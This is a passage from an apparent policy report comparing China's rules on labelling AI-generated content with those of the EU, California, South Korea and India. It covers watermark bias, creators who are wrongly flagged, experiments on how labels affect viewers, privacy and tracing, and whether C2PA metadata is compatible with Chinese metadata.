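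Watermark detection errors affect some groups more than others. In a 2025 study by Xie, described by Nemecek and colleagues, native and non-native English speakers wrote essays under the same rules on permitted AI help. The AI changed more of the non-native speakers' text, which left a stronger watermark in their essays and led to more false accusations. AudioMarkBench, a benchmark covering 25 languages, found that after certain distortions, detectors more often mistook unmarked speech for marked speech when the speaker was a woman.

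Both results concern watermark detectors, which look for a deliberately added signal. Classifiers have no such signal to look for, and OCPL reports that they can also have higher false-alarm rates for some groups. Little of this work addresses Chinese directly. The major text watermark benchmarks use only English, although the way language models divide Chinese text into units could change how strong a watermark appears. Only one of the seven benchmarks, AudioMarkBench, reported results by language or population group, so a Chinese platform would have little evidence to help it choose a watermark.

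### Small firms and wrongly flagged creators

Nobody seems to have published figures for what compliance costs a small company. Part of the cost hardly depends on size, because a firm with a few hundred users needs the same metadata, export function and paperwork as ByteDance. Buying access to a larger company's model does not remove the burden. HexCode describes one of the CAC's September cases, in which the authorities penalised a Jiangsu company for failing to complete its own security assessment, even though its two websites passed questions to other companies' models. The labelling duty probably applies to such companies too, because the Sichuan firm had to label what its mini-program produced.

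Small platforms face a harder task than small toolmakers because they have to detect other companies' content. Xiaohongshu, which receives over nine million posts a day, has spoken of a huge team of human reviewers. A small video site can't match that. According to the July notice, local authorities had summoned some small and medium platforms for failing to enforce the tags.

The main problem for creators is being wrongly flagged. OCPL reports complaints from Xiaohongshu and Weibo users who wrote their own posts, following popular templates, and had them marked as AI-generated. Digital artists have had the same problem, and some now livestream their drawing to prove that a person did it. Where a platform limits the reach of undeclared AI posts, as Xiaohongshu does, a mistaken flag could also reduce a creator's audience.

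The Measures include no appeal procedure for these creators. Appeals are also rare elsewhere. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people contest an AI label on human-made work. OCPL argues that false flags also weaken the labeling system, because frustrated creators look for ways to avoid detection, and the tools they find work equally well for people who want to deceive.

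### The case for partial coverage

Defenders of the rules can accept most of this and still think the rules worthwhile. Zhang argues in a commentary that making a tag a condition of publishing leaves less room for malicious rumours and fraud. Removing the marks from a single fake is easy, but someone who posts thousands must remove them and make a false declaration every time, and replace the accounts that platforms close. OCPL starts from a more critical view but reaches a similar position. It considers full accuracy out of reach and suggests aiming to keep AI disinformation low enough to preserve public trust, through periodic campaigns.

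The argument is strongest for people who make little effort to deceive. Wang, the guesthouse owner, would probably have left the label on his clip. The argument is weaker for organised deception, because software can strip marks in bulk and a 9.9-yuan tool adds almost nothing to the cost per video. Operators still put their accounts at risk and may be traced. Xinhua cites a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which said that the time needed to establish responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12 in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news. A single investigation is weak evidence, and an operator who uses a model that doesn't mark its output leaves no such record to follow.

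Susser and colleagues defend watermarks on different grounds, comparing them to wastewater testing, which lets health officials track a disease through a city without testing each resident. Watermarks that are too unreliable to establish whether one video is genuine could still show how much AI content a platform carries and how fast the amount is growing. To use China's labels this way, researchers would need access to the platforms' data and an estimate of how many marks are lost.

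## Which content should be labelled: China compared with other jurisdictions

Since the Measures took effect, South Korea, India and the EU have begun to apply their own labelling rules, and California set its law to start on 2 August 2026.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and India's amended IT Rules, which govern online intermediaries, followed in February. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August. It divides duties between providers, which develop or market AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable. According to the law firm Steptoe, it gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so there is hardly any record of compliance yet. The European Commission says about 190 companies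 and organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply by the end of July. California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A year later, a second law, AB 853, postponed the act's start and added duties for platforms.

| | China | EU | California | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Generative AI output, with a stricter duty for realistic media | Realistic images, audio and video |
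| Visible label | Where a service could mislead the public | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Provider must offer it; user decides | Notice that AI made the output | Prominent label or spoken notice |
| Hidden mark | Metadata | Machine-readable mark; the code adds a watermark to signed metadata | Provider, system, time and a unique number | Allowed, if the user also gets a notice | Metadata with a unique number, where feasible |
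| Platform duty | Check files, add notices, update the record | None under the AI Act; separate risk duties for the largest platforms | From 2027, show provenance data and keep it intact | None in the Act | Large platforms collect and verify declarations, then label |
| Exemptions | Copies without a visible label on request; AI not offered to the public | Minor editing; personal use; lighter duty for art and satire | Providers with up to a million monthly users | Obvious AI use; internal use | Routine editing; good-faith documents |
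| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Loss of legal protection for user content |

### Label broadly, or only what may deceive?

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* describes China as the only country whose nationwide rules strictly require labels on every kind of AI content. This is more accurate for metadata labels than for visible ones, which are required only if a service could confuse the public. The EU also requires hidden marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and its rules differ most from China's in the labels viewers can see.

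In the EU, Article 50 requires a visible label only on deepfakes and on text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described a broader principle in June, when she said Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Taken literally, that right would justify a visible label on all AI-made or AI-altered content.

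The AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July, applying this definition involves considering who is likely to see the content, including any children or elderly people, but not the maker's intentions. A realistic AI-made video of a chief executive congratulating staff is a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, nor are mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement.

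China's list in Appendix B is based on the type of service. A text-to-image tool on that list would probably label a harmless picture of a sphinx along with everything else it makes, and labelling everything is easy to automate. Under the EU approach, somebody has to judge each picture. Harmless images then need no label, but the decision is left to the advertiser or publisher, who may prefer not to label the picture.

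The EU guidelines settle some editing cases that the Chinese rules leave open. Correcting grammar, polishing style slightly or translating a text does not require the hidden mark, but a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning does. Removing a person from a photograph requires the mark if it changes the picture's meaning. Erasing a passer-by from the background would usually not make the photograph a deepfake, although the Commission is stricter about news pictures. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) argues that beauty filters, extended backgrounds and face swaps need finer categories than real and fake. The optional EU icons partly provide these by distinguishing generated from modified content, whereas China's metadata uses the same value for both.

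China has extended visible labels to fiction. AI-made micro-dramas have needed a notice in every episode since 1 September 2026. On 17 September the broadcasting regulator told a press conference that all broadcast and online programmes generated, produced or aired with AI must carry a label, the financial news service 财联社 (2026) reported in *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识*. The regulator also insisted on human review at key stages of production and of the finished programme, and banned AI remakes that distort existing works, known in slang as "AI魔改".

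Viewers of a drama already know that the story is invented, so a label does little to prevent false beliefs about the world. They can learn from it how the producers made the drama, and perhaps that no actor performed a scene. Like China, the EU has not exempted fiction. Under the EU rules, producers must disclose that an actor has been digitally made to look younger, though in a way that does not spoil the film. They need not disclose an AI-generated prairie behind real actors, but the Chinese regulator's broad wording could well cover such a scene.

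Experiments on viewers give limited support to either approach. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after reading and believing a warning that it was fake. An "AI-generated" notice is vaguer than that warning, so it may well do less to reduce a video's influence.

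Labels do no better against persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference to their opinions, their judgements of accuracy or their willingness to share, although nearly 95% of those who saw an authorship label believed it. This need not mean the labels failed, because AI authorship doesn't make a good argument worse, but it is evidence against relying on labels to protect people from mass-produced propaganda.

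Labels can also reduce trust in true content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

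*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI images made false claims less credible, as intended, but also made true claims less credible. When some images were labelled, participants also found false claims more believable if they appeared with an unlabelled photograph taken by a person. Neither China nor the EU requires a label on a genuine photograph with a false caption, so labelling AI images could make such captions more believable under both systems.

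Only one of these experiments used Chinese participants (Li and Yang, 2024, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility, and Sharing Intentions for Misinformation*). It tested about 950 people online and found that labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, message credibility or sharing intentions. It took place before the Measures took effect, and people who now see such notices every day may respond differently. None of the five studies compared the Chinese notices for confirmed, possible and suspected content.

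The main concern these findings raise about a wide rule is that people may trust accurate content less, because the rule labels far more of that content. A narrow rule reduces this risk but leaves more AI content unlabelled, and viewers may take it for real. The studies measured reactions to single posts or short series, so they do not show which problem would be greater across a whole country's media.

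### Who carries the duty?

China's labelling duties apply to the AI tool's provider, the platform and the person who posts the content, whereas the EU's mostly do not extend to platforms. According to the European Commission, hosting services, platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI content are not responsible under the AI Act, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt, even when they post deepfakes on social media.

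In China, Wang would now have to declare that the Maybach video was AI-generated, and the platform would have to check its metadata. In the EU, the maker of the video tool would have to add a hidden mark, but Wang would not have to tell viewers that the video was AI-generated unless it counted as advertising for the guesthouse. Xu's invented gambling story would probably fall under the same personal exemption, so nobody would have to tell readers that AI wrote it, though defamation law might still apply.

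Europeans can instead check content with free detection tools, which companies that sign the code must offer for their own marks. Under the Commission's interpretation, viewers first encounter the information in a hidden mark when they use such a tool. This helps a journalist with a suspicious video, but people who suspect nothing won't check, and China's notices are supposed to reach those people.

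The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, and lists prominent markings as one way to do so. They must also report their moderation decisions to a public database. Sekwenz counted about 153 million statements filed there under "synthetic media" by late April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in nearly 130 million of them and reducing its reach in 19 million, but labelling it in only 1.4 million, or about 1%. The database doesn't show how often platforms label content without reporting it, or whether they removed an item because it was synthetic.

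California's law takes a middle course. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data, show users that it exists and not knowingly strip it. They do not have to judge whether files without this data are AI-generated. This avoids the wrongful suspicions that Chinese creators complain about, but it leaves fakes without provenance data unlabelled. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must also let buyers embed provenance data in genuine photographs. If enough people do, the absence of this data will become more informative, which is the condition that Susser and colleagues set for signatures to be useful.

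India's rules are the closest to China's. Providers of AI tools must label realistic synthetic media and embed metadata in it. Large social platforms must ask users to declare such content, check the declarations by technical means and display a label. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection for what users post. South Korea's Act applies the duty to businesses that offer AI products and services, but not to people who only use them to make something.

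Of these arrangements, only a duty on platforms to detect AI-generated content can cover content from tools that ignore the law, such as a foreign app or a modified open model. But detection leads to labelling errors. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. Those warnings concerned a subject rather than the use of AI, so the rates do not apply to AI labels. Such errors show why Sekwenz wants platforms to explain a label and let users contest it, which the Measures do not require.

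The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says that content published before the EU duties began needs no label, whereas China's order on short-video tags requires platforms to review their archives.

### What may the hidden record reveal?

China's metadata identifies the company and the file but has no field for the user's name. California requires similar metadata, covering the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique number. Both sets of metadata identify the service, which is useful to anyone who wants to know which tools produce the most fakes.

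Identifying the user takes one more step, which Chinese law makes easy. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions require services to verify users' real identities, such as through a phone number or identity document, before letting them publish, and also to keep logs. An investigator who has the file number can ask the company which account it belongs to and who owns that account. The investigator can also look for the user in the log of who received an unlabelled copy.

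The free-speech objection is that this chain can be used against a satirist as easily as against a fraudster. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of 409 laws and policies on online information, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) distinguish "truth-policing", in which the state decides what is false, from rules on provenance, or where content came from. They find that new regulation since 2023 has shifted towards provenance and other methods that do not judge individual claims. In principle this shift benefits free expression, but China uses both methods together. The CAC removes content that it considers false or harmful, and police can detain people for spreading rumours, so a record of origin can lead them to the speaker. People who know this may decide not to share political jokes, and removal statistics would not capture that self-censorship.

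Chinese officials answer that anonymity harms people. In the announcement carried by zgm.cn, the CAC said the public had called for faster legislation, stronger technical supervision and more responsibility for platforms. When strangers clone someone's voice, as happened to Lei Jun, the victim needs to know who did it, and a label that only warns viewers does not identify the culprit. The law professor Zhang Linghan also counts tracing among the purposes of labels. India's rules explicitly provide for disclosing an offender's identity to a victim who complains, where the law allows.

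The Macau gambling rumour weakens both arguments a little. Police found Xu within days, months before the metadata became compulsory. Real-name registration was already enough to trace a post on a registered account, whether the aim was to catch a swindler or silence a critic. The metadata adds most once people have downloaded a file, forwarded it and posted it elsewhere. It then exposes amateurs more than professionals, because a gang that makes scam videos has a strong reason to strip it, while someone sharing a joke about an official may not know it exists.

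Other jurisdictions limit the tracing of content from the service that generated it to the person who used that service. California bars providers' detection tools from revealing provenance data that could be tied to a particular person. The European Commission considers that marks should record how content was made, not who made it, and that information about the creator should not be processed for this purpose. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) makes even the provider's name optional. Logging is also optional, and companies that choose it must give users control over what is stored and for how long. Detection services must delete uploaded content once they have checked it.

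The privacy terms became clearer during drafting. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft contained privacy safeguards for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata. It argued that general data protection law was not enough, because companies would disagree about what counts as personal data, and that metadata should leave out identifying information by default. The final code recommends richer metadata only if it leaves out privacy-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, the code encourages companies to store it separately from the AI mark. A European court could still order a company to hand over account data that it holds, but the code does not require the company to build up the logs.

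### One file for two systems

A company that sells an image tool in both China and Europe would like one file to satisfy both sets of rules. The code calls for metadata with a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp. The news media standards body IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA, a provenance standard from an industry coalition, meets those criteria, although the code does not name it. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that C2PA stores signed information and hashes of the content in the file, and checks signatures against a list of trusted users.

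Neither record can replace the other, because a C2PA record lacks the "AIGC" field that Chinese platforms look for and a basic Chinese record has no signature. A JPEG file can hold both, since they occupy different parts of it. The tool should write the Chinese record first and then add the C2PA signature, so that the signature covers the finished file. To follow the European code, it would also add a watermark, which China encourages.

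When someone posts the file in China, the platform adds its own entry to the metadata. This changes the file, so the C2PA hash no longer matches and checking software reports an alteration. A platform could prevent this by signing a new C2PA record that refers to the old one, but Chinese law does not require it to. A file that satisfies both systems when it leaves the AI tool can therefore fail the European check after one lawful upload.

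Text is even harder to mark because pasted text cannot carry metadata. The code therefore requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It describes such watermarks as less reliable and allows companies to limit use of the detector to verified experts. China makes hidden marks in running text optional, so a chatbot that complies with the Measures could still fail to meet the code's requirements.
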